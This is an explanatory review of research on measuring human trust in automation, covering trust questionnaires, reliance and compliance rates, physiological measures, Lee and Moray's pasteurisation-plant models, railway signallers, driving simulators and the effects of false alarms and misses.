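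The two factors might also be an artefact, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, because all the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive. If some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, or miss the change of direction, the five negative items will cluster even if people have only one attitude. Researchers could test this by adding a negative trust item, such as "I have no confidence in this system", and a positive distrust item, such as "I see no need to guard against this system". If the new items grouped by content, that would support two attitudes, while grouping by direction would point to an artefact.

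Alarcon and colleagues found that general tendencies to trust and distrust lie on one continuum. This is also evidence against the view that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, but it concerns lasting traits rather than a person's view of one machine. The dispute is therefore still open, but researchers can report separate trust and distrust scores without settling it. Readers can then combine the scores if they want to, whereas they couldn't recover both from a single published average.

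An example shows what an average can hide. Anna and Ben both operate the pasteurisation plant's pump and both fill in the Jian scale.

| | Seven trust items | Five distrust items | Single score | Separate trust score | Separate distrust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 on each | 4 on each | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 6 on each | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Ben's trust answers add up to 42. After reversal, his distrust answers become four 1s and a 2, which add up to 6. His total is 48, which divided by 12 gives 4.0, the same as Anna's score.

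Anna may have started last week and have no opinion yet. Ben may have watched the controller hold the flow for years and then heard that an intruder had got into the plant's network. Anna needs experience with the controller, while Ben needs somebody to investigate. Averaging each person's answers gives them the same score. The three-item version has no distrust items, so Anna would score 4 and Ben about 6, which would make him look like a contented user.

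Ben may have ticked high numbers without reading the items. Reverse-scored items are useful partly because they pull the scores of such respondents towards the middle. Anyone who reports separate scores for trust and distrust therefore needs another way to catch careless answers, such as an item that tells respondents which number to tick.

### What a score means, and when to ask

Even an accurate trust score does not show whether the person trusts the system too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make scores on a different trust questionnaire easier to interpret. They asked 711 people about facial recognition in policing and 227 about biometric payments, and matched the scores to descriptions such as "I mostly trust it". They treat the top description, complete trust, as a possible sign of overtrust. That seems a sensible default, but whether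 a person's trust is well calibrated still depends on what the particular system can do.

Questionnaires may also disrupt a task if researchers give them during it, and they depend on memory if given afterward. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, add that workers may answer safety questions the way their employer expects, and that asking participants about trust may make them focus on it.

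Researchers can practically repeat a questionnaire between sessions. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control on the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Within a session, researchers can ask a single question about trust, or ask only whether it has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last answer. This records changes in much finer detail, but researchers can't check the internal consistency of a single item.

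### What people do

System logs can record behaviour without interrupting anyone. For an operator who supervises automation, researchers can calculate four rates:

- Reliance is the share of periods without an alarm in which she leaves the automation alone.
- Compliance is the share of alarms or recommendations that she acts on.
- Checking is how often she verifies what the automation does or recommends, for example by reading the flow meter herself.
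- Takeover is how often she switches to manual control.

Researchers usually read frequent checking or takeover as a sign of low trust, and high reliance or compliance as a sign of high trust. But Kohn and colleagues warn that workload and risk also affect these behaviors. An operator may rely on the automation only because she is busy, or check it often only because she is bored. People also rely more on themselves when the stakes are high. The time or effort that checking takes matters too, and some experimenters deliberately increase it, for example by adding a 30-second delay. An operator who stops checking because of the delay doesn't necessarily trust the automation more.

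Compliance with advice is also an imperfect measure of trust because people often agree with an adviser by coincidence. Suppose an operator and an automated adviser each judge 80% of batches correctly as good or spoiled, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of batches (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if the operator never looks at the advice. Some researchers therefore count only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the recommendation.

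Response time can also be a misleading measure of trust. Researchers treat a quick decision to accept advice as a sign of trust, because the person did not stop to evaluate it. But they also treat a slow reaction to an alarm or a failure as a sign of trust, because the person had stopped paying attention. Kohn and colleagues report that the evidence on reaction times is mixed.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

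None of these rates shows whether the operator relied on the automation at the right times. To find that out, researchers need to know when the automation was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right times. In 20 of them, participants decided on their own, saw the advice and then made a final decision.

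Imagine that an operator judges 100 batches in this way, with the following results.

| Her first judgement | The advice | Batches | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her final decision matches the advice in 94 batches, which suggests she accepts nearly everything. The traditional measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations she follows, which here is 16 out of 20, or 80%. But in 10 of those 16 batches, she had already made the same mistake on her own, so the advice did not mislead her.

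Ten of the 22 studies used a newer pair of measures that leave out the batches on which she and the adviser agreed from the start. Relative AI reliance is how often she corrects a mistake when the advice is right, which is 18 times out of 20, or 90%. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps a correct judgement when the advice is wrong, which is 4 times out of 10, or 40%. She is therefore much better at accepting good advice than at rejecting bad advice. Her accuracy still rises from 70% to 82%, slightly above the adviser's 80%.

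These measures are the best available for separate decisions with known answers, but they have weaknesses. Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice may change how they treat it, because it forces them to think about the problem. As with misuse, judging people in hindsight can also be unfair. An operator who sensibly follows every recommendation because she cannot spot the wrong ones would have a relative self-reliance of zero. Also, the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were beginners.

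Very reliable systems, where researchers worry most about complacency, also provide almost no data on whether an operator can reject bad advice. If the adviser is right 99 times out of 100, a hundred batches will contain about one piece of bad advice, and the operator might have got that batch wrong even without the advice.

### Eyes, skin and brain

Researchers hope that physiological signals can track trust from moment to moment without interrupting the operator. Eye tracking is the most practical candidate. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), participants watched aircraft and other targets on a simulated map. When an automated agent flagged a suspicious target, they accepted or rejected the alert. The agent was designed to be 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the researchers told participants which level to expect. Ten of the twelve participants provided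 usable data.

Wang and colleagues had participants fill in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks. Between questionnaires, they estimated trust with a formula that raised the estimate after a correct alert and lowered it after an error. They put trust and reliability on the same scale from 0 to 100, and labelled trust more than 5% below reliability as under-trust and trust more than 5% above it as over-trust. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from eye movements.

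When the model labelled a moment as under-trust or over-trust, the label was correct 82% of the time on average. The model detected 88% of the moments of under-trust but only 51% of the moments of over-trust. A plant that used such a monitor to catch complacent operators would therefore miss about half the moments of over-trust.

It is also doubtful whether the labels represent trust. Most of them came from the formula, which depends on the agent's recent successes and failures, so the model may have partly learned how people's eyes move after the agent makes a mistake. The comparison with reliability assumes that a trust score of 80 matches a system that is right 80% of the time, which the questionnaire does not guarantee. With ten participants, the result is also weak evidence of how well the model would work for a new operator.

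Workload may also explain why an operator spends more time moving their eyes around the screen, for example when the map is crowded or the situation is confusing. Wang and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of under-trust, because the person is checking up on the agent. Eye tracking seems more convincing as a measure of checking than of trust. It can show that an operator has not looked at the flow meter for ten minutes, whatever the reason.

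Brain imaging has similar problems. Hopko and Mehta reviewed 11 studies that manipulated trust in automation and reported where brain activity changed. Most used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and the rest used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). In one fMRI study, participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, aided by advice that was 60% reliable. In an EEG study, the adviser was presented as an expert or a novice and gave correct answers 90% or 60% of the time.

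The locations of the brain signals linked to trust varied a great deal between studies. Most researchers changed how often the machine was right, so the signals may have reflected participants noticing errors or working harder to deal with them. One study linked trust to the anterior cingulate cortex, which Lyons's slides list as a possible marker of suspicion. Researchers therefore cannot tell from activity there alone whether a person is feeling trust or suspicion.

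Skin conductance and heart rate are easier to record but even harder to interpret. Kohn and colleagues list both as possible signs of trust or of perceived risk. Skin conductance rises with arousal, which an operator may feel because she doubts the controller or because a tank is about to overflow. Hopko and Mehta note that a faster heartbeat can mean physical effort or anxiety, and they doubt that such signals can distinguish the components of trust.

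To show that a signal tracks trust, researchers should vary the machine's reliability and the operator's workload separately. A useful signal would change with reliability when workload is constant and stay fairly stable when only workload changes. Until a signal passes that test with new people, it is safer to treat it as a measure of attention or arousal.

### Choosing a combination

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answers and can stop the task. They can record each participant's decision before and after each piece of advice, and give the full Jian scale after each block of trials, with the items shuffled and separate scores for trust and distrust. Between uses of the full scale, they can ask a single question every few trials. If they record eye movements or brain activity, they should also vary workload.

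Simulators are well suited to logging when an operator relies on the automation, checks it or takes over from it, and eye tracking can show what she checked. Researchers can also schedule failures and observe how she responds to a fault she might meet once in ten years at work. They can give her the short form of the scale during natural pauses, with at least one distrust item added, and the full scale at the end.

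In a control room, the best basis for measuring trust is the system's existing log, together with records of workload and of what later turned out to be wrong. Brief questionnaires at the end of a shift can help explain the log, provided that managers cannot see who gave which answers. fMRI is impractical because operators cannot work inside a scanner, and wearable sensors do not yet separate trust from effort well enough to justify acting on their readings. Because serious failures are rare, the plant also needs regular simulator sessions to test whether its operators would reject bad advice or take over in time.

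## Does trust decide when people take control from automation?

In a simulated pasteurisation plant, researchers can compare how much operators say they trust a pump's controller after each run with whether they left the pump on automatic. In the early experiments, trust predicted that choice fairly well, but only when combined with the operator's self-confidence, general preference for manual or automatic control, and current setting. Later studies of railway signallers and drivers suggest that how much trust affects the choice also varies a good deal between people and between jobs.

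### Trust and use in the pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated process and rated their trust in its automation. Trust and use were strongly correlated, with operators using the automation when they trusted it and doing the work by hand when they didn't. They also watched distrusted automation more closely.

Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a flaw that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. An operator could therefore stop trusting one pump and leave the rest of the plant on automatic.

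Muir and Moray also concluded that trust rests at first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability, but this order has not held up. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant in new software and repeated the procedure with 12 male students. Dependability was the best predictor of trust from the beginning and generally remained so. Because of this failure, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) set out to replicate the study again in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists the original as having one failed replication. That label applies to the order in which trust develops, not to the correlation between trust and use.

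The correlation has a different weakness because a fault can both lower trust and give the operator a practical reason to take over. If a pump stops holding the flow, a sensible operator will switch to manual regardless of her trust in it. To show that trust itself makes the difference, researchers would have to change trust without changing the pump's performance. The harmless flaws come close to this, since an operator who switches a pump to manual because of a flaw that doesn't reduce its output is probably acting on distrust.

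### Two faults in sixty trials

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment, published in 1992, in which Lee and Moray tracked trust from one trial to the next. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

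Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series equation, which predicts each rating partly from the rating before it. In general form, it is:

trust(t) = *a* × trust(t − 1) + *b* × performance(t) + *c* × performance(t − 1) + *d* × fault(t) + *e* × fault(t − 1) + random error

Here *t* is the trial, performance is how well the plant did, and fault is the size of the fault, which Lee and Moray coded at four levels. The coefficient *a* measures how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that a value of 0.5 fitted the inertia of trust well in this earlier work.

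A carry-over of 0.5 means trust closes half of the remaining distance on each trial. Suppose a fault lasts one trial and knocks 4 points off an operator's trust. If nothing else happens, and the small delayed terms *c* and *e* are left out, she will be 2 points down on the next trial, 1 point on the one after and half a point on the third.

The equation goes back only one trial. Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials, but this did not improve the fit (Raeth and Reising, 1998, *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*). Older faults still affect current trust through their effect on trust in the previous trial, so this result doesn't mean that operators forgot them.

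Raeth and Reising wanted to use the equation for combat pilots, so they added a term for danger and a longer memory. They based these additions on the literature because the original experiments, run in a simulated dairy, had put people in what they call benign conditions. A model fitted to people who face no danger may leave out considerations that dominate in other settings.

### Trust minus self-confidence

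To decide whether to take over from automation, an operator needs some idea of how well she would do by hand, as well as how much she trusts the automation. Lee (1992) tested this in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, through a series of experiments with a semi-automatic plant. Operators rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control.

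As Gao and Lee summarise the resulting model, an operator's use of automatic control depended on three things:

- her trust minus her self-confidence
- how much she had used automatic control on the previous trial, which is the inertia in her behaviour
- a constant bias towards automatic or manual control, which differed from person to person.

In an invented example, an operator's self-confidence stays at 6 out of 10. She switches to automation only when her trust in it is more than 2 points above her self-confidence, and back to manual control only when her trust is more than 2 points below it.

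| Stage | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fault | 7 | 6 | +1 | Automatic |
| After one fault | 5 | 6 | −1 | Automatic |
| After a second fault | 3 | 6 | −3 | Manual |
| Some time after the repair | 5 | 6 | −1 | Manual |
| After a long run of good results | 9 | 6 | +3 | Automatic |

After one fault, she trusts herself more than the controller, but she leaves it running and takes over only after the second fault. Once the controller is repaired, her trust in it must rise above 8 before she hands the pump back, although that trust was only 7 at the start of the table.

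Her trust is 5 in two rows, but the pump is on automatic in one and on manual in the other, so nobody could tell from her trust score alone which setting she was using. Personal bias further weakens the link between trust and control. If a colleague gave the same ratings but had a bias worth 2 points towards automatic control, the gap after the second fault would count as −1 for him, and he would not take over at all.

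In Lee's second experiment, the time-series model with individual biases explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three controllers. The model also described operators' choices under different faults in his third experiment. The biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that they did more than improve the model's fit.

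Those high percentages describe the whole model. An operator who had the pump on automatic in the last trial will probably have it on automatic in this one, and an operator who generally likes automation will generally use it. A model that includes both facts could predict her choices quite well with only modest help from trust, so trust and self-confidence may account for considerably less than the total.

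*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what happened before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. But when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic, and operators kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. A simple comparison of trust and self-confidence does not easily explain this result.

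These operators could see that their own control was going badly, so a lack of information about it can't be the explanation. They may have expected the disturbance to defeat the automation as well, in which case trust and self-confidence would fall together and the gap between them would hardly change. They may also have been too busy to reconsider the setting. However, *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites research with the simulated plant in which participants did turn to the automation once they could no longer manage by hand, even though it was unreliable.

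### How a threshold produces inertia

The time-series model describes inertia without explaining it. Gao and Lee tried to explain it by adapting decision field theory, in which a person weighing two options gradually develops a preference and acts when it crosses a threshold. They extended the theory from single decisions to a chain of decisions, where each choice of setting affects what the operator sees next.

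Their model puts capability, belief, trust and self-confidence on the same scale, which in their examples runs roughly from 0 to 1. It repeats four steps:

1. The operator's belief about the controller moves part of the way towards its true capability. With a perfectly clear display it moves the whole way at once. With a display setting of 2 it moves half of the remaining distance, and with a setting of 10 only a tenth.
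2. Her trust moves a fraction *s* of the way towards that belief, plus some random noise. Self-confidence follows her belief about her own ability in the same way.
3. Her preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence.
4. If the pump is on automatic, she switches to manual when the preference falls below −θ. If it is on manual, she switches back when the preference rises above +θ.

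Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5 and θ at 0.27. Suppose that the controller's capability drops from 1.0 to 0.4, and that the operator correctly judges her own capability to be 0.7. With a display setting of 2 and no random noise, the equations give the following.

| Steps since the fault | Belief about the controller | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
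| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.28 |

She has been better than the controller since the fault, but she takes over only at step 7. Her belief lags behind the facts, her trust lags behind her belief, and she then waits until the difference is big enough. She would switch at step 5 with a perfectly clear display, and at step 30 with a display setting of 10 and the same threshold.

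She might also never switch. If the controller's capability had dropped to 0.5, her preference would settle at −0.20, short of the threshold, and would cross it only if random noise pushed it. The model therefore implies that operators will tolerate a controller somewhat worse than they are indefinitely. A threshold may still be reasonable, since switching takes effort and an operator who reacted to every small difference would constantly change the setting.

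Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. Participants tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or having to recycle it, and could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. The experimenters introduced faults that affected either automatic or manual control and made them larger as the trials went on. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how participants divided their time between automatic and manual control.

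Gao and Lee chose several of the model's values to fit these same data, so the percentages do not show how well the model would predict new behaviour. The results of changing one value at a time are more informative. Those below are for participants who heard the meaningful sound and faced the manual faults first.

| Version of the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Chosen values | 79% |
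| Display conveys capability perfectly | 80% |
| Trust matches belief at once (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| Trust never responds to belief (*s* = 0) | 38% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 4% |

The model works only if trust responds to the controller's capability, but the slowness of that response contributes little. Making trust follow belief immediately reduces the fit by 2 percentage points, while removing the threshold makes the fit very poor. So the inertia in these data seems to come mostly from people's reluctance to change the setting, and much less from slow trust.

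That conclusion needs some caution, because a threshold also improves the model's fit for another reason. Participants usually spent a whole trial on one setting. A model without a threshold switches back and forth within a trial, so it fits badly even if it gets the timing of the main switch right.

The all-or-nothing pattern also explains why the relation between trust and use is curved. In the curve Gao and Lee fitted to their simulated operators, the chance of using automatic control was about 11% when trust was 0.5 below self-confidence, 61% when the two were equal, and 95% when trust was 0.5 above. A small change in trust can therefore change the operator's choice when trust and self-confidence are about equal, but even a large change may have no visible effect when they are far apart. Trust and reliance should thus correlate only weakly in a workplace where nearly everyone trusts the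 system far more than themselves, or in one where nearly everyone trusts it far less.

Inertia also depends on whether operators can watch the automation while they are not using it, as they can with a radar display but not with a pump controller. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators stopped using both kinds of automation at the same rate when it failed, but those who could observe it went back to it sooner after the repair. Gao and Lee suggest this may be why studies disagree about how quickly people return to automation that has recovered.

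### When the partner is a person

If trust in a machine works like trust in a colleague, it should predict delegation to both. In the first of the two experiments in *The dynamics of trust*, the relation between participants' trust and their allocation of work was broadly the same for human and automated partners, though weaker for human partners.

The second experiment found that people also considered how trustworthy they seemed to a human partner, which suggests a possible reason. An operator may hand over a task to a colleague, or keep it, because of what the colleague will think of her. The more motives like this people have, the less of their behaviour trust explains. Trust may therefore have had its strongest influence in the pasteurisation experiments with machines, because the participants had few other reasons to prefer one setting to the other.

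### Signallers and an automatic route setter

Railway signallers have many other reasons for taking control. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers in four British signalling centres, all of whom had worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller watches ARS and is responsible for making sure that the right routes are set at the right time and in the right order.

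Signallers rarely turn ARS off completely. More often they set a route themselves before ARS can, or disable it over one section of track. These interventions took an average of 6 to 8 seconds. A signaller chose not to use ARS at all in only one of the 24 observation periods, so a study that recorded only whether the automation was on or off would have found almost no variation in its use.

For 90 minutes, a researcher noted every 5 seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea. They spent most of the rest planning and communicating. Individuals varied widely, even at the same workstation at the same time of day. Intervention ranged from 1% to 19% of the period, and quiet time from 4% to 66%.

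Each signaller also rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS". Balfe and colleagues ranked the signallers at each workstation by how much they intervened. As in the laboratory, the 8 people in the low-intervention group reported more trust than the 5 in the high-intervention group. The difference was about 1.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic.

In the laboratory, Muir and Moray had found that trust rested mainly on competence. Signallers who intervened a lot, however, differed from those who intervened little in their ratings of statements about understanding ARS, but not in their ratings of any of the three statements about its competence. Perhaps all the signallers already considered ARS competent, so their competence ratings differed too little to matter. Signallers who understand how ARS chooses can also tell when they need to step in. They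 may intervene less because they make better predictions, and their higher trust may be only a by-product.

Trust was not related to monitoring either, although people watched untrusted automation more in both Muir and Moray's research and Lee's fourth experiment. Monitoring is part of a signaller's job. Everyone in the study did it regularly, and nobody left his workstation for as long as three minutes. A duty to monitor can keep operators watching the screen even when they trust the automation. But the comparison involved only 14 people, and it combined two kinds of monitoring that Balfe and colleagues had recorded separately. Signallers often sat up and watched intently between interventions, and sat back during quieter spells. Trust might affect how much of each kind a signaller does, even if it doesn't affect the total.

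The positive findings also need to be read with care. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, there were 57 possible comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, which is more than chance would suggest, although a person's answers to similar statements are not independent of one another.

One of the nine is odd because signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although Balfe and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that ARS does not indicate which route it will set. People who like a system may agree with any favourable statement about it. If so, the ratings of understanding may partly reflect general approval, and the case that understanding is the main factor in trust is weaker than the paper's title implies.

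Two of the signallers were each observed twice without any major disruption. One behaved almost identically both times. The other intervened far more in one session than in the other, although he was at the same workstation and reported that both days ran smoothly. Signallers filled in the questionnaire only once, so his trust might have changed between sessions. But an experienced operator's trust in a system he has used for years seems unlikely to change that much without an incident, so something else probably determined how often he intervened.

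### Drivers with different reasons

A recent driving experiment suggests what some of these other reasons might be. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people aged 19 to 31 drive through a simulated city in a car that could steer itself and control its own speed. Once the automation became available, they could turn it on and off as they liked. It could complete the whole route without error, but the researchers didn't tell the drivers this.

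Construction zones along the route made the driving more complex. The simulation paused at some intersections, and the drivers rated their trust in the automation, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident, each from 0 to 100.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each driver. In the model, trust, perceived risk and workload each depend on their own previous value, on whether the car is in a construction zone, and on a steady drift over time. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if her trust is above her personal threshold, her perceived risk is below a second threshold, or her workload is above a third. A driver with little trust in the car may therefore still let it drive on an empty road.

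Counting the thresholds that each driver's predicted states crossed gives the following picture.

| What changed the predicted setting | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Trust alone | 6 |
| Perceived risk alone | 3 |
| Trust and perceived risk | 2 |
| Trust and workload | 1 |
| None of the three | 4 |

Trust played a part for 9 of the 16 drivers. For three others, perceived risk alone could account for the model's predictions. Trust tended to change slowly while perceived risk changed fastest, so risk more naturally explains why a driver takes over on entering a construction zone and hands control back a minute later.

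The table does not establish why each driver changed the setting. The model matched the recorded setting more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers, but such accuracy is easy to reach when people seldom switch. For one driver, the model predicted no switches and was still right 90% of the time. It scored perfectly for two drivers with no active threshold, which means they never changed the setting during the period analysed.

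In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain took the 7 drivers whom the model had described well, fitted it to the first half of each drive, and predicted the second half. The model was more than 80% accurate for 4 of them, and for one of these it predicted all three takeovers. For two others it was only 41% and 36% accurate, which is worse than a coin toss. Five minutes of driving may reveal a driver's thresholds, but apparently not reliably.

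This model leaves out self-confidence, which Lee and Moray found necessary, and theirs leaves out perceived risk. Nobody has shown which model is better here. The two factors may overlap, since a driver who doubts that she can merge safely by hand has low self-confidence and also sees a high risk of an accident. But Lee and Moray's model predicts that she will keep the automation on because her self-confidence is low, while this model predicts that she is more likely to turn it off because she perceives a high risk. An experiment that asked drivers to rate the risk with and without the automation could distinguish between the models.

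### When the operator has little choice

In all these studies, researchers infer something about people from a choice of setting. The inference gets weaker as the choice becomes less free.

Workload is the mildest constraint. It mattered for only one of the 16 drivers, but Jeevanandam and Jain point out that their drivers had no second task. A signaller dealing with a delayed train and a ringing telephone may have no time to set a route himself, even if he distrusts ARS.

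Someone who will be held responsible for an accident may check the automation or take over more than her trust in it would lead her to. That responsibility may also make her reluctant to overrule a system her employer has approved. Which of these happens probably depends on whom the organisation blames when things go wrong, which a trust questionnaire will not measure.

Rules and equipment can remove the choice between manual and automatic control. At one of the centres that Balfe and colleagues visited, signallers had to lower the barriers of level crossings themselves and confirm by camera that the crossing was clear, which took between 3% and 9% of their time. ARS has no part in this task, so the time spent on it is not evidence of distrust in ARS. Defaults can also influence the choice. Every trial in the orange juice experiment began on automatic, so some of the participants' apparent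 preference for automation may have been a preference for leaving things as they were. Other systems can refuse or reverse an operator's attempt to take over, so a log of who had control may not match what the operator wanted.

The same problem arises with AI agents that ask a person for permission before they act. A user who approves 98 of 100 requests may trust the agent, but she may also be approving without reading, or have asked only for things that are easy to undo. Another user might turn on automatic approval, watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong. He would approve everything but could still be supervising more closely than she does, like a signaller who leaves ARS running and steps in for a few seconds at a time. An approval rate measures compliance. To infer trust from it, one would also need to know what the user checked, how much harm a mistake would have done, whether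 she could have done the task herself and whether refusing was practical.

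## How do errors and long error-free runs change what operators trust?

An operator who sees a pump controller fail twice in one shift may trust it less than it deserves. If she instead sees it run for months without a fault, she may stop checking it.

### Why a failure moves trust more than a success

The two pump faults in Lee and Moray's simulated plant lowered trust sharply, but two faults are too few to show why trust falls more after some faults than others. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle report an experiment in which up to 12 of 40 recommendations were wrong.

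The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they thought they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it would be wrong.

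| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust by two to four times as much as a correct one raised it. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants followed it and gave up a correct answer, but by only 3.7 points when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally bad in both cases. They also found a contrast effect, in which participants judged the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had been wrong at first and by 1.2 when they had already been right. For wrong advice, the corresponding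 difference (5.0 against 4.2) was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that people are only partly rational in how they adjust their trust. But the contrast effect may be sensible, because advice that corrects a mistake is more useful than advice that repeats what a person already knows. Outcome bias is harder to justify, but participants chose when to follow the wrong advice. They may have followed it mainly when their trust was already high and so had further to fall.

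Operators aren't necessarily biased when a failure lowers their trust more than a success raises it. Suppose an operator's trust stands at 80 for a controller that is right 80% of the time, and each result moves it 5% of the way towards 100 or towards 0. A success then adds 1 point and a failure removes 4, but successes are four times as common, so her trust stays at 80 on average. She learns more from a failure because she expected a success. If this explanation is right, the imbalance should be larger for more reliable aids, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the adjustments. Participants still learned to tell the aids apart. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%.

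### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an alarm that sounds when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a fault that doesn't set off the alarm. In theory, each error should affect a different behaviour. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make the alarm less believable when it sounds, while misses should reduce reliance because they make its silence less believable. If the plant's flow alarm gives many false alarms but never misses a fault, the operator can safely ignore the flow meter until the alarm sounds.

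In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with an imperfect alarm knew which kind of error to expect.

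Compliance was as the theory predicted. Students with the perfect alarm responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds on average, and students whose alarm often missed failures were just as fast, at 0.37 seconds. Those whose alarm often gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they double-checked the gauge.

Reliance did not fit the pattern as neatly. Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students tracked the target before anything happened in a trial, since someone who trusts the alarm's silence can give the target their full attention. Misses worsened tracking, as expected. But false alarms worsened it at least as much, even though silence always meant that the gauge was safe for the students who got false alarms. The false alarms may have made students doubt the alarm in general, or the noise itself may have distracted them. Other experiments disagree with this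 one about whether misses also affect compliance, so misses may lower it a little in some tasks.

This experiment had only seven or eight students per group and false alarms in 80% of the quiet trials, so it can't show how much reliance would suffer from a more ordinary alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an effect in the opposite direction. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved, probably because responding to fewer alerts left them more attention for flying. False alarms may therefore harm an operator's other work if she keeps investigating them but help it if she stops.

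### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

When faults are rare, an operator who doesn't respond to most alarms may have learned that most of them are false, even though she may look careless. Suppose the flow has a real problem in 1% of the periods in which the alarm could sound. The alarm detects 95% of these problems and sounds falsely in 5% of the periods without one. Over 10,000 periods, it would sound for 95 real problems and give 495 false alarms, so only about 16% of alarms would be real.

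| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16%. The general formula for this share, known as the positive predictive value, is:

true share = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

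The alarm's silence is far more informative than its sounding, because nothing is wrong 99.95% of the time when it is silent. Operators therefore have good reason to rely heavily on its silence but to comply only cautiously when it sounds.

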